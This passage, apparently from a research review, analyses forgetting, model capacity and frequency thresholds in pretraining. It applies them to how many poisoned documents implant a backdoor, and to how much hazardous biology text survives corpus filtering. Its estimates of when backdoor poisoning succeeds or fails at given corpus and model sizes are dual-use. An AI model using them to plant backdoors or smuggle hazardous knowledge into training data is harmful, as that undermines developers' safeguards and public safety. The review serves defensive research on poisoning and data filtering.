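Later experiments tracked forgetting for much longer. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B with 7,814 documents added. Nearly all of the documents were real, and most were inserted only once. The released model, trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as an almost perfect control. The re-run model retained 68% of the peak effect of one exposure after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

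These figures support the logarithmic rule over a period about ten times longer than the original experiment. Banaei and colleagues took their first reading an average of about 500 updates after an exposure. Chang and colleagues fitted a line to verbatim repeats in their 7-billion-parameter model, and starting from that first reading, it predicts about 72%, 41% and 15%. The two models differ in size and batch size, so the close match may be partly luck.

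In the finished model, however, documents from early in this stage had about the same effect as documents from late in it. The early documents had a much larger effect at first because the learning rate was still high, which almost exactly offset the greater forgetting. A researcher who tested only the finished model would have concluded that it forgot nothing. The experiment also supports adding up the gains, as the invented example does, because the average effect grew in direct proportion to the number of exposures, from 1 to 32. After the full official post-training, 89% of the effect of a single exposure remained.

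Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting through test scores in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They inserted benchmark questions with their answers into OLMo-7B's training four times, which raised the model's accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 more steps, or about 100 billion tokens, 87% of the increase had disappeared. This interval is close to the extrapolated threshold for the same model. In a 124-million-parameter model, even questions repeated 144 times left no measurable advantage after enough further training.

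What a model retains depends on when it sees a text as well as how often. Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during certain parts of training in 1-billion-parameter models. The finished models had not memorized texts inserted only in the first quarter, but they memorized texts inserted only in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout training. Bordt and colleagues, however, found that evenly spread repeats had the strongest effect. In *When to Review* (2026), a small model's recall of old facts differed by 23.8 percentage points between two review schedules with the same budget. Gottesman and colleagues found that frequency alone did not explain which facts their models learned and forgot between checkpoints.

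Researchers disagree about whether forgetting is ever complete. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reported that the amount a model retains levels off above zero, at a baseline that rises with model size and repetition. Bordt and colleagues reproduced such a plateau by training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, but it disappeared when they used fresh text. They conclude that new data drives forgetting. But a model that no longer answers a question may still hold a trace of the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined 54 cases in which a 4-billion-parameter model had come to fail every test question about a fact. In the median case, the model still retained 69% of the original gain in the probability it assigned to the sentence stating that fact.

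Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard procedure that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step *i* and λ the strength of the decay, an update made at step t₁ keeps this share of its direct weight at step t₂:

w = (1 − γᵢλ) multiplied over all steps i from t₁ + 1 to t₂

By this calculation, updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training no longer contributed directly to the final model. The same was true of updates from the first 10% of training for Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models forgot faster than the formula alone implies. They tested only benchmark questions and caution that unique strings such as passwords may behave differently. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that training and weight decay cause less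 forgetting in larger models.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, estimated how much text it takes to keep a fact in a model despite forgetting. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and inserted paraphrases of four of the invented passages. Every 1,000 steps, a program adjusted the amount of inserted text so that the model's knowledge followed a rising target. After about 6.5 million tokens per passage, or 0.003% of the training data, the final model answered 25% of questions about the passages correctly. That is about 15 times as much text as 250 poisoned documents contain. It is probably more than necessary, because the program inserted text from the start of training, and much of what the model learned early would later fade. The estimate comes from a single corpus, so it is consistent with either hypothesis.

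### Fabricated facts at wide spacing

The spacing between exposures seemed to matter much less in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), in which Sun, Miller and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM-8B while inserting absurd claims, such as that the ocean floor is a marketplace for "symphony dreams". One exposure every 1,200 batches was enough for the model to predict the claim's unusual keywords perfectly. In a related experiment, recall stayed almost perfect whether the exposures came every 25 batches or every 800.

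This result conflicts less with a learnability threshold than it seems to. A gap of 1,200 steps is only a twentieth of the 24,000 steps extrapolated for OLMo-7B. Each batch also contained just two examples, so the inserted claim supplied half of the update, compared with one sequence in 2,048 for Chang and colleagues. Recall was near its ceiling across the whole range, so a moderate effect of spacing would not have shown up.

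The model remembered claims that contradicted common knowledge for more than 10,000 steps after the last exposure. It forgot sensible sentences with the same keywords much faster, and it also quickly forgot scrambled versions. Most hazardous papers agree with the rest of biology, so a model may forget them faster too, as it did the sensible sentences, if the result carries over from fine-tuning to pretraining.

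### New facts late in training

A fixed number of documents would also have less effect in a longer run if models became worse at learning as training went on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They took OLMo checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, trained them further on biomedical abstracts, and inserted the same kind of invented passages ten times. Later checkpoints learned the new facts less well and lost more of their earlier abilities.

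Kim and colleagues attribute this to a fall in knowledge entropy throughout pretraining. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a model draws on the units in its feed-forward layers, which store much of its factual knowledge. They argue that as the model relies on fewer units, new facts keep overwriting the same units. When they boosted the inactive units in the final checkpoint, the model learned more and forgot less, but still did not match a mid-training checkpoint.

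The results of Kim and colleagues may appear to contradict those of Chang and colleagues only because the two groups measured different things. Chang and colleagues found that the immediate gain from an exposure does not change during pretraining. Kim and colleagues measured what remained after a whole period of further training, which also depends on forgetting. They also trained on a new subject, mostly at about four times the learning rate that the late 7-billion-parameter checkpoint would have had, and they caution that the effect may not appear in ordinary pretraining. The poisoning experiments give another reason to doubt that it does, because late Pythia checkpoints learned a backdoor as readily as early ones.

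### When a constant number seems to be enough

The forgetting curve offers a rough check on the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents works at every corpus size. Suppose that documents are spread evenly over a run of *T* tokens and that the model loses each gain completely after τ tokens. The average share of a gain left at the end is then

d · [log₁₀(τ / T) + 0.43] if T is at most τ

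0.43 · d · τ / T if T is larger than τ

The number of documents needed is inversely proportional to this share. This number grows slowly with the size of the corpus while the training run is shorter than τ, and in proportion to the corpus once the run is longer than τ.

The prediction depends on how τ varies with model size. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo-7B, with 5.9 times the parameters of OLMo-1B, took about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same amount. The table compares two assumptions: that τ is 100 billion tokens for every model, and that it is proportional to model size and equals 100 billion for OLMo-7B.

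| Comparison | Corpus growth | Predicted rise in documents needed, fixed τ | Predicted rise, τ proportional to model size | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, 600 million parameters, 6 to 24 billion tokens | 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.8-fold | Less than 2.5-fold |
| Backdoor, 2 billion parameters, 20 to 80 billion tokens | 4-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.8-fold | Less than 2.5-fold |
| Backdoor, compute-optimal series, 12 to 260 billion tokens | 22-fold | 8.1-fold | None | Less than 2.5-fold |
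| Inserted texts, 8 billion parameters, 100 to 500 billion tokens | 5-fold | 5-fold | 5-fold | Weaker memorization at the same count |

Neither assumption fits every backdoor result. A fixed τ is compatible with the fourfold comparisons but predicts too much dilution in the compute-optimal series, unless larger models learned more from each document. A proportional τ explains the compute-optimal series, because τ then grows with the corpus, but it predicts too much dilution when only the corpus grows. All the backdoor results would fit if τ were proportional to model size and about ten times longer than for invented facts. This would give a 1.6-fold rise in the fourfold comparisons and no rise in the compute-optimal series. Slower forgetting is plausible for a backdoor, because ordinary text never contains the trigger and the backdoor's success rate fell only logarithmically under clean training.

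Bordt and colleagues found that increasing model size can mask the effect of dilution. In a 124-million-parameter model, 12 repeats of a benchmark question raised accuracy by 18 points after twice the compute-optimal amount of training, but had no detectable effect after 15 times that amount. With the corpus fixed at 7 billion tokens, enlarging the model from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters increased the accuracy gain from four repeats from 5 points to 20. When model and corpus grew together at the compute-optimal ratio, the gain from four repeats rose from 6 points to about 16 and then levelled off.

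If τ is 100 billion tokens and *d* is 0.25, the formula implies that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens keeps, on average, only about 1% of the initial gain from an exposure. In a training run that long, the fraction of hazardous documents should determine what the model learns. But if forgetting levels off and the model permanently keeps even 2% of every gain, that remainder would outweigh everything else, and the number of hazardous documents would matter again. None of these experiments could detect so small a remainder.

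## Data-mixture experiments and the theory of limited capacity

Limited storage, like forgetting, may prevent a model from ever learning a rare fact. A model can't retain everything in its training text, and training may fill its capacity with more frequent patterns. A fact would then have to reach a minimum frequency before the model learned it, and below that frequency extra exposures would have little effect.

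### Invented biographies in web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a minimum using biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random. Each time a biography appeared in training, a program shuffled its five sentences and picked one of five wordings for each, so the model rarely saw the same text twice. The researchers mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of more than a trillion tokens of educational web text, and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The mixing ratio was the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence about a person and required the exact answer, which guessing would produce 0.44% of the time.

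The table shows the average accuracy of three runs of a 70-million-parameter model, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mix.

| Mixing ratio | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

The change was even more abrupt for a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, whose accuracy rose from the level of guessing at a ratio of 0.3 to 80% at 0.4. Increasing model size at a fixed ratio had a similar effect. Small models learned almost nothing, but above a critical size accuracy quickly rose past 60%. The critical size was larger at lower ratios. The transitions also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure of how well a model predicts text, so they don't result from counting only exact answers.

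Gu and colleagues also found a transition in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained these models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, less than one token per parameter. Those two transitions may therefore show only how fast a large model learns at the start of training. The evidence for a lasting threshold comes from the smaller models.

Training two of the models for longer hardly improved their accuracy, which stayed near zero. At a ratio of 0.2, the researchers extended the 70-million-parameter model's run to 512 billion tokens, which exposed it to each biography about 3,000 times. They also trained the 410-million-parameter model four times as long, which exposed it to each biography about 200 times.

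They then measured how many steps the smaller model needed to reach 40% accuracy at different ratios. From a ratio of 0.8 down to about 0.4, the number of steps was proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the mixing ratio. Exposures are proportional to *r* times the number of steps, so the model needed the same number of exposures throughout this range, as the count hypothesis predicts. At lower ratios the number of steps grew faster. In a power law fitted to ratios between 0.3 and 0.55, steps grow as *r*^(−3.84), so halving the ratio multiplies the number of exposures needed by about seven. Using exposures in place of documents in S\* ∝ T^a gives an *a* of about 0.74. At a ratio of 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the power law predicts. If there is a ratio below which no amount of training is enough, *a* rises to 1 as the ratio approaches it. Results from the same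 model and the same facts can therefore support either hypothesis, depending on how densely the facts occur.

### The same number of exposures at different densities

A model that has learned nothing after 3,000 exposures might just need more. A better test is to compare runs with equal exposures and different densities. Gu and colleagues provide such runs, although they designed them to test whether discarding some of the biographies would help the model learn the rest. The table shows results for their 410-million-parameter model at a mixing ratio of 0.2. The exposures and gaps are calculated from the length of a biography, about 100 tokens. Accuracy is measured over all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies were discarded.

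| Biographies kept | Training tokens | Exposures to each | Tokens between exposures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 32 billion | 50 | 640 million | 0.4% |
| 1.28 million | 128 billion | 200 | 640 million | Near zero |
| 800,000 | 32 billion | 80 | 400 million | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 32 billion | 89 | 360 million | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 32 billion | 100 | 320 million | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 32 billion | 200 | 160 million | 23.5% |

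With 320,000 biographies, the model saw each one 200 times and learned nearly all of them, scoring close to the 25% maximum. With 1.28 million biographies and a run four times as long, it also saw each one 200 times but learned almost none. The frequency of each fact explains this difference, because it was a quarter as high in the longer run. The count hypothesis can't explain it, because the number of exposures was the same, and neither can the overall fraction, because biographies made up 20% of the tokens in every run.

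The transition is sharp. Discarding 80,000 of 800,000 biographies raised the amount learned from almost nothing to the equivalent of about 510,000 biographies. The 410-million-parameter runs at other ratios are consistent with the same threshold. With all 1.28 million biographies, the model failed at a ratio of 0.3, which left about 430 million tokens between exposures, and succeeded at 0.4, which left 320 million. However, these are single runs, and only the longer run separates the effect of frequency from that of the number of exposures.

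The result also held for real people. Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mix that was 10% this text. Discarding half the people quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. In another run, they kept everyone but replaced some of the prose with short entries containing only name, birth date and occupation. Each fact then appeared about three times as often in the same number of tokens, and the model learned 20 times as many facts. A threshold of this kind therefore applies to statements of a fact, not to tokens. One page that lists a method's key quantities several times could contribute more to a model's learning them than a long paper that mentions them once.

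In the poisoning experiments, the number of gradient steps that included poisoned text seemed to matter. To see whether it also mattered here, Gu and colleagues trained with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences while keeping the number of passes over the biographies the same. Doubling the batch size doubles how often a biography appears per step but leaves its share of the tokens unchanged. Accuracy followed the same pattern at all three sizes, though small batches did slightly better at the higher ratios. They conclude that how efficiently a model learns facts depends on frequency per token rather than frequency per step.

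Forgetting between exposures is unlikely to explain the failures. The learnability threshold is about 100 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. If it scales in proportion to model size, it would be about 6 billion tokens for a 410-million-parameter model, roughly nine times the widest gap in the table. This comparison is rough because the learning rates differed.

### How much a model can store

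To explain the threshold by limited storage, we need to know how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models only on invented biographies. Because they generated every attribute at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a set of biographies contained. A city chosen at random from 200, for example, contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. They then used a trained model's errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

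After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. Training on 1,000 differently worded biographies of the same person worked at least as well as 1,000 passes over identical text. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

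Other estimates differ somewhat. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds about 2.2, counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the evidence as a range of 2 to 4. The argument that follows requires only that capacity be proportional to the number of parameters, whatever the exact figure.

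By any of these estimates, the biographies would have fitted in the model. The five attributes of each of Gu and colleagues' invented people contain about 46 bits, so 1.28 million people come to about 58 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is only 7% of the capacity of a model with 410 million parameters. The model learned most of the biographies at a ratio of 0.4. At lower ratios it still had enough capacity for them, but training used that capacity for something else.

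### Why training leaves out a rare fact

Gu and colleagues explain this by analogy with the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a bag of limited size gets the most value by packing the items worth most per unit of space. Training reduces a model's average prediction error, so the value of storing something is how much it reduces that error.

Their theory treats a well-trained model as the best possible predictor that stores at most *M* bits about its training data. Suppose first that the data contain only facts, each of which comes up with frequency *p*. Storing one more bit about a fact saves one bit of error each time the fact comes up, so it lowers the average error by *p*. The lowest achievable error is

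F₁(M) = C + p · max(H − M, 0)

Here *H* is the total information in the facts and *C* is the error that would remain if the model knew them all. Each bit the model stores reduces the error by the same amount until it has stored everything. The amount learned therefore grows in proportion to model size, as Allen-Zhu and Li found, with no threshold.

Now suppose that facts make up a share *r* of the training data and web text the rest. Let F₂(M) be the lowest error on web text for a model that spends *M* bits on it. The first bits go to the most common patterns in the language and later bits to rarer ones, so each additional bit is worth less than the one before. The value of one more bit is:

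- spent on a fact: r · p
- spent on web text: (1 − r) · (−F₂′(M))

The second expression contains the slope of the error curve, with a minus sign because error falls as capacity grows. As long as a bit of capacity is more useful for web text than for the facts, the best predictor stores none of the facts. Because all the facts have the same frequency, they become worth storing at the same point.

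For example, suppose a fact comes up once every 100 million tokens, so that storing one bit about it reduces error by 0.00000001 bits per token. A small model that still lacks many common patterns might reduce error twice as much by using that bit of capacity for web text, so it doesn't learn the fact. In a larger model that already has those patterns, using the bit for web text might reduce error only half as much as storing the fact, so the model learns the fact. More training at the same ratio doesn't change either reduction, which would explain why thousands of exposures had no effect.

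To find how the threshold depends on model size, Gu and colleagues use the standard finding that a model's error on web text falls as a power of its size:

F₂(M) = C + A · M^(−α)

The slope of this curve gives the value of one more bit spent on web text as A · α · M^(−α−1). A fact's frequency in the whole mix is f = r · p. If facts make up only a small share of the data, 1 − *r* is close to 1, and the two values are equal when

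f_threshold ≈ A · α / M^(α+1)

The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where *M* can be either the model's capacity or its number of parameters, since the two are proportional.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that training continues until the model has found the best use of its capacity, and that the facts and the web text have no information in common. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), which also treats training as the allocation of limited capacity, proposes that different fields share their common knowledge and differ mainly in their rare knowledge. On this view, the model can learn most of the biology in a pathogen paper left in the training data from harmless text, and only the paper's unusual details must themselves appear often enough for the model to learn them.

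Discarding data has also helped in other work. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) report that when training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity allows, and that the shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others. They propose removing facts from the training data to fix this. Filtering out hazardous text also frees capacity, but we don't yet know whether this makes the remaining hazardous facts easier to learn.

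### Evidence for and against the capacity theory

Gu and colleagues checked the exponent with 10,000 biographies that made up 1% of the training data. They divided the biographies into 100 groups with widely differing frequencies and trained models of several sizes on the full mixture. For each model, they defined the threshold as the frequency of the most common group on which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. They also measured how the error on web text fell with model size, which gave α = 0.283 and therefore a predicted exponent of 1.283. A model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer according to the measured exponent, and 19 times rarer according to the predicted one.

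They also tested published models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, works and places. Because they could not count how often each fact appeared in the training data, they measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. This threshold fell roughly as a power of model size within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though at different rates. A fit to 30 models also gave reasonable predictions for the OLMo family. But the relationship is loose, and when they used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% range was 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

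Both checks support the predicted effect of model size, but neither can show whether the number of exposures or their frequency matters. Page views measure neither quantity, and within any one run, the number of exposures to a synthetic biography is proportional to its frequency. The evidence that frequency matters rather than the number of exposures comes from the longer runs at a ratio of 0.2.

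Interference, a different mechanism, could produce a threshold with a different exponent. Smith and colleagues assume that a fact's signal grows with its frequency *f* as f^β, and that the interference it must exceed falls as 1/√N, where *N* is the number of independent directions in which the model can represent facts. The threshold frequency is then proportional to N^(−1/(2β)). With their simplest reference values, β = 1 and *N* proportional to the number of parameters *M*, the threshold is proportional to M^(−0.5), so a model with ten times as many parameters could learn facts that are only about three times rarer. They caution that their data can't confirm the individual exponents.

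Allen-Zhu and Li provide the strongest evidence that frequency is not all that matters. They trained models on a mix in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the models had stored only a twentieth as much about them as models trained without the other biographies. More training at the same ratio closed most of this gap, which shrank to threefold after 300 exposures, 1.5-fold after 600 and 1.3-fold after 1,000. If learning depended only on whether frequency exceeded a threshold, the extra training should not have helped.

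In this experiment, ten times the exposures in 80 times the text gave nearly the same result, which corresponds to an exponent *a* of a little over 0.5. The recovery is consistent with the capacity theory, because there is no benefit to storing random facts that appear too rarely to learn. They slow down the learning of the useful facts but don't permanently displace them. Web text, by contrast, contains an almost endless supply of patterns that are worth learning.

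The effect of the added text depended strongly on its content. When the other seven eighths repeatedly described only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful biographies as well as it would have from those biographies alone. A special token at the start of each useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could serve the same purpose, since a model can learn during training which sites are rich in knowledge. A backdoor's trigger resembles such a token because it marks the documents that follow the unusual rule. This might partly explain why unrelated text dilutes backdoors so little, but no experiment has tested it.

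### From a threshold frequency to a number of documents

Gu and colleagues don't discuss poisoning or filtering, but their formula implies something about the number of documents needed. The derivation below is an inference from it. If a model of size *M* learns a fact only above a certain frequency, then in a corpus of *T* tokens the fact must appear at least this many times:

threshold count = f_threshold × T ∝ T / M^(α+1)

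Under compute-optimal training, *T* grows in proportion to *M*. One factor of *M* then cancels, leaving

threshold count ∝ M^(−α)

Because α is small, the threshold count changes slowly when the model and corpus grow together. If both are 20 times larger, the predicted exponent multiplies the count by 20^(−0.283), or 0.43, and the measured exponent multiplies it by 20^(−0.152), or 0.63. But if the model stays the same size, the threshold count grows in proportion to the corpus.

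| Change | Threshold frequency | Threshold count |
|---|---|---|
| Model and corpus both 20 times larger | Multiplied by 0.02 to 0.03 | Multiplied by 0.43 to 0.63 |
| Corpus 20 times larger, same model | Unchanged | Multiplied by 20 |
| Model 20 times larger, same corpus | Multiplied by 0.02 to 0.03 | Multiplied by 0.02 to 0.03 |

A threshold set by frequency can therefore look like a fixed count. In the main poisoning series, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded at every model size. The same results would have appeared if the number needed had fallen from 240 for the smallest model to just over 100 for the largest.

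The near-cancellation depends on the exponent being close to 1. If the exponent were 0.5, as in the interference account, the threshold count would grow as the square root of model size under compute-optimal training. It would be about 4.5 times higher for a 20-fold larger model, a difference Souly and colleagues would have noticed.

It also depends on the developer following the compute-optimal rule. The developers of OLMo 3 7B trained it on more than 40 times the recommended amount of text. If a frequency threshold applied, this would raise the number of appearances needed by the same factor.

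### Runs that changed only the amount of text

With model size held fixed, the number of poisoned documents needed did not grow in proportion to the amount of training text, either across the half-size and double-size corpora or in fine-tuning. A frequency threshold therefore can't explain the constant count.

This doesn't prove that backdoors have no frequency threshold, since the poisoned documents may have been frequent enough to stay above it. In the pretraining runs that varied only the corpus, the 250 poisoned documents were at most about 320 million tokens apart on average. The 410-million-parameter model in the biography experiment learned facts that appeared once every 360 million tokens, and larger models should be able to learn rarer ones. If a backdoor is no harder to learn than a biography, all of those pretraining runs were above the threshold.

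A simple way to reconcile the results is to suppose that a model needs both enough exposures and a high enough frequency:

documents needed = the larger of n_min and f_threshold × T

Here n_min is the number of exposures that a model needs when the material is dense. While the corpus is small relative to the model, n_min is the larger term and the count hypothesis holds. Once the corpus is large enough, the second term is larger and the fraction hypothesis holds. The 70-million-parameter model in the biography experiment showed both patterns. The number of exposures it needed was constant at ratios above 0.4 and grew rapidly as the ratio fell below that. The transition between the two patterns was gradual, so the formula's switch from one term to the other is too abrupt.

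The formula leads to a prediction that researchers could test at moderate cost. If the biography threshold is about one appearance per 380 million tokens for the 410-million-parameter model, scaling it by either exponent gives about one per 600 million tokens for a 600-million-parameter model. If the same threshold applied to a backdoor, 250 documents would no longer be enough to implant it in a corpus of more than about 150 billion tokens. The longest poisoning run at that size used 24 billion tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the limit would be between 2.5 trillion and 3.6 trillion tokens, which is less than developers now use for some models of that size. This second estimate extrapolates 17-fold in model size from a threshold for a different kind of material, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

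Other fixed-size experiments have found dilution, including one by Wei and colleagues. The texts they repeated most had 256 copies each, so each text appeared about once every 390 million tokens in the 100-billion-token corpus and about once every 2 billion in the 500-billion-token corpus. The biography threshold, scaled to their 1-billion-parameter model, is about one appearance per 1.1 billion tokens, which lies between those two frequencies. This agreement is only suggestive, because recalling a passage differs from recalling a fact.

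Dilution at a fixed model size can also be gradual. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the total amount that a model at full capacity memorizes stays constant as its dataset grows and is divided equally among the items. Doubling the data then halves what the model retains of each item, with no threshold. This happens when all the items have the same value per bit of capacity. The capacity theory predicts a sharp threshold only when materials with different values per bit compete for capacity.

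### Whether one simple behaviour escapes the threshold

Unlike a collection of biographies, a backdoor gives the model only one thing to learn. But in the capacity theory, the number of facts doesn't directly affect the threshold. Each fact competes for capacity on its own frequency, and whether it is learned depends on how much prediction error each stored bit removes. A single biography that appeared once every 640 million tokens should therefore be learned no better than one that appeared equally often in a collection of 1.28 million biographies.

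For a fact, storing one bit saves one bit of error per appearance. For a behaviour, the two can differ. Suppose that a behaviour takes *K* bits to store and saves *G* bits of error every time it comes up. Each bit spent on it is then worth G/K times as much as a bit spent on a fact of equal frequency, so

threshold for the behaviour = threshold for a fact × K / G

This formula extends the theory and does not appear in Gu and colleagues' paper. If a behaviour took 50 bits to store and saved 500 bits in each document, a model could learn it at a tenth of the frequency. A switch to German after a trigger might well take this few bits to store, because the model already knows German and only has to learn when to use it. The switch then affects every word that follows, so learning it could save many bits in each document.

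However, the saving is probably smaller than the length of the text suggests. Once a few German words have appeared, the model can tell from them that more German will follow, so the trigger helps mainly with the first few tokens. The same is true of gibberish. A simple behaviour should therefore have a lower threshold than a fact, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to have no threshold. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also treats reusable rules and separate facts as competing for the same limited capacity.

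Gu and colleagues found thresholds for learning two simple procedures. In one experiment, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with worked examples of calculating the slope of the line through two points. They then mixed the modified collection with general web text. Accuracy on new slope problems stayed low until the collection's share of the mixture or the model's size passed a critical value, then rose sharply. In one run, the model solved 60% of the problems after seeing fewer than 5% of all possible ones, so it had learned the procedure rather than memorized answers.

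The other procedure was finding the largest of 30 numbers. Its examples made up less than 0.02% of the mathematical collection, and a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy at a mixing ratio of 0.5 after fewer than 3,500 examples. Accuracy again changed abruptly with the ratio and with model size, so a threshold can occur even when there is only one thing to learn.

These experiments are weaker evidence for a capacity threshold than the biography experiments. The researchers did not extend the runs at low ratios to see whether more examples would have been enough, so the models may only have needed some minimum number of examples. Calculating a slope also takes several steps of arithmetic, which is harder for a small model than switching languages. At a ratio of 0.5, the examples of the second task made up about 0.01% of all training tokens, many times the share of poisoned documents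 in the larger corpora of Souly and colleagues. A backdoor could have a threshold well below any share either group tested.

Learning a hazardous laboratory method is probably somewhere between learning a biography and learning a backdoor. The method's quantities, temperatures and strain names are arbitrary, like a birth date, so the model has to store each one, and storing them reduces its error only on documents about that method. The model may be able to infer the rest of the procedure from general biology it learned from harmless text, which would take little extra capacity. Gu and colleagues expect different kinds of knowledge to have different frequency thresholds, so that a mixed collection shows no single sharp transition even though each piece of knowledge may have its own. A model trained on imperfectly filtered text could therefore learn the outline of a method at a frequency too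 low for it to learn the exact quantities.

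## Models trained on filtered data with some hazardous text left in

Several groups have filtered a corpus to remove a whole subject, trained models on the rest and tested what the models knew about that subject. Most of the filters missed some text, so these models come closest to what a developer would release. Such a study would have to vary the number of missed documents and the size of the corpus separately to show whether the number or the fraction of missed documents matters.

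### Biology filtered out of a 550-billion-token run

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text in the main phase, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions in the final phase. In each phase, they filtered the data with either the term list alone or the two-stage filter, which adds a classifier. The term list alone removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about weapons-related biology that serves as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

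Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, on 1,076 questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer without showing it the options side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

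| Filter, main phase | Filter, final phase | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Term list | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Two-stage | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare the options. On the multiple-choice test, their lead over guessing was between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's.

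The experiment varied the filter's strictness but used only one model size and one corpus size. The two-stage filter lets through every document the term list does, and possibly more, so it must have missed at least as many hazardous ones, but nobody measured how many more. The four filtered models differ by less than three points on either test, and each multiple-choice score, based on 868 questions, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase. That model probably trained on more hazardous text than any other filtered model. They left its scores out of their comparison but released the model, so another group could test it.

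Many relevant documents probably remained even after filtering with the term list. The 0.94% comes to 3.9 million documents. If the classifier was right about these, and the term list caught 98% of all relevant documents, the list missed about 80,000. Those would contain roughly 100 million tokens, or 0.02% of the corpus. This is a rough inference, and the number would be higher if the list caught less than 98% of the relevant documents among ordinary web pages.

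That is more than 300 times the 250 documents that implanted a backdoor, yet the model did no better than guessing on the second test. But the hazardous documents left in the data, unlike the poisoned ones, did not all teach the same rule. The test score is also an average over hundreds of facts, so learning the answers to ten of the 868 multiple-choice questions would have raised it by only about 0.7 points, too little to detect. The model could therefore have learned a few methods well and still scored near chance.

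The unfiltered model also scored fairly low on the multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 64.6%. A filtered model trained on that much text might learn more from the hazardous text the filter missed.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers related to biological threats, a total of 305 million tokens over two passes. They report that the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models protected only by post-training methods. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that this resistance comes from the filtering, because they could speed up or slow down relearning in the same models without changing what the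 models initially output.

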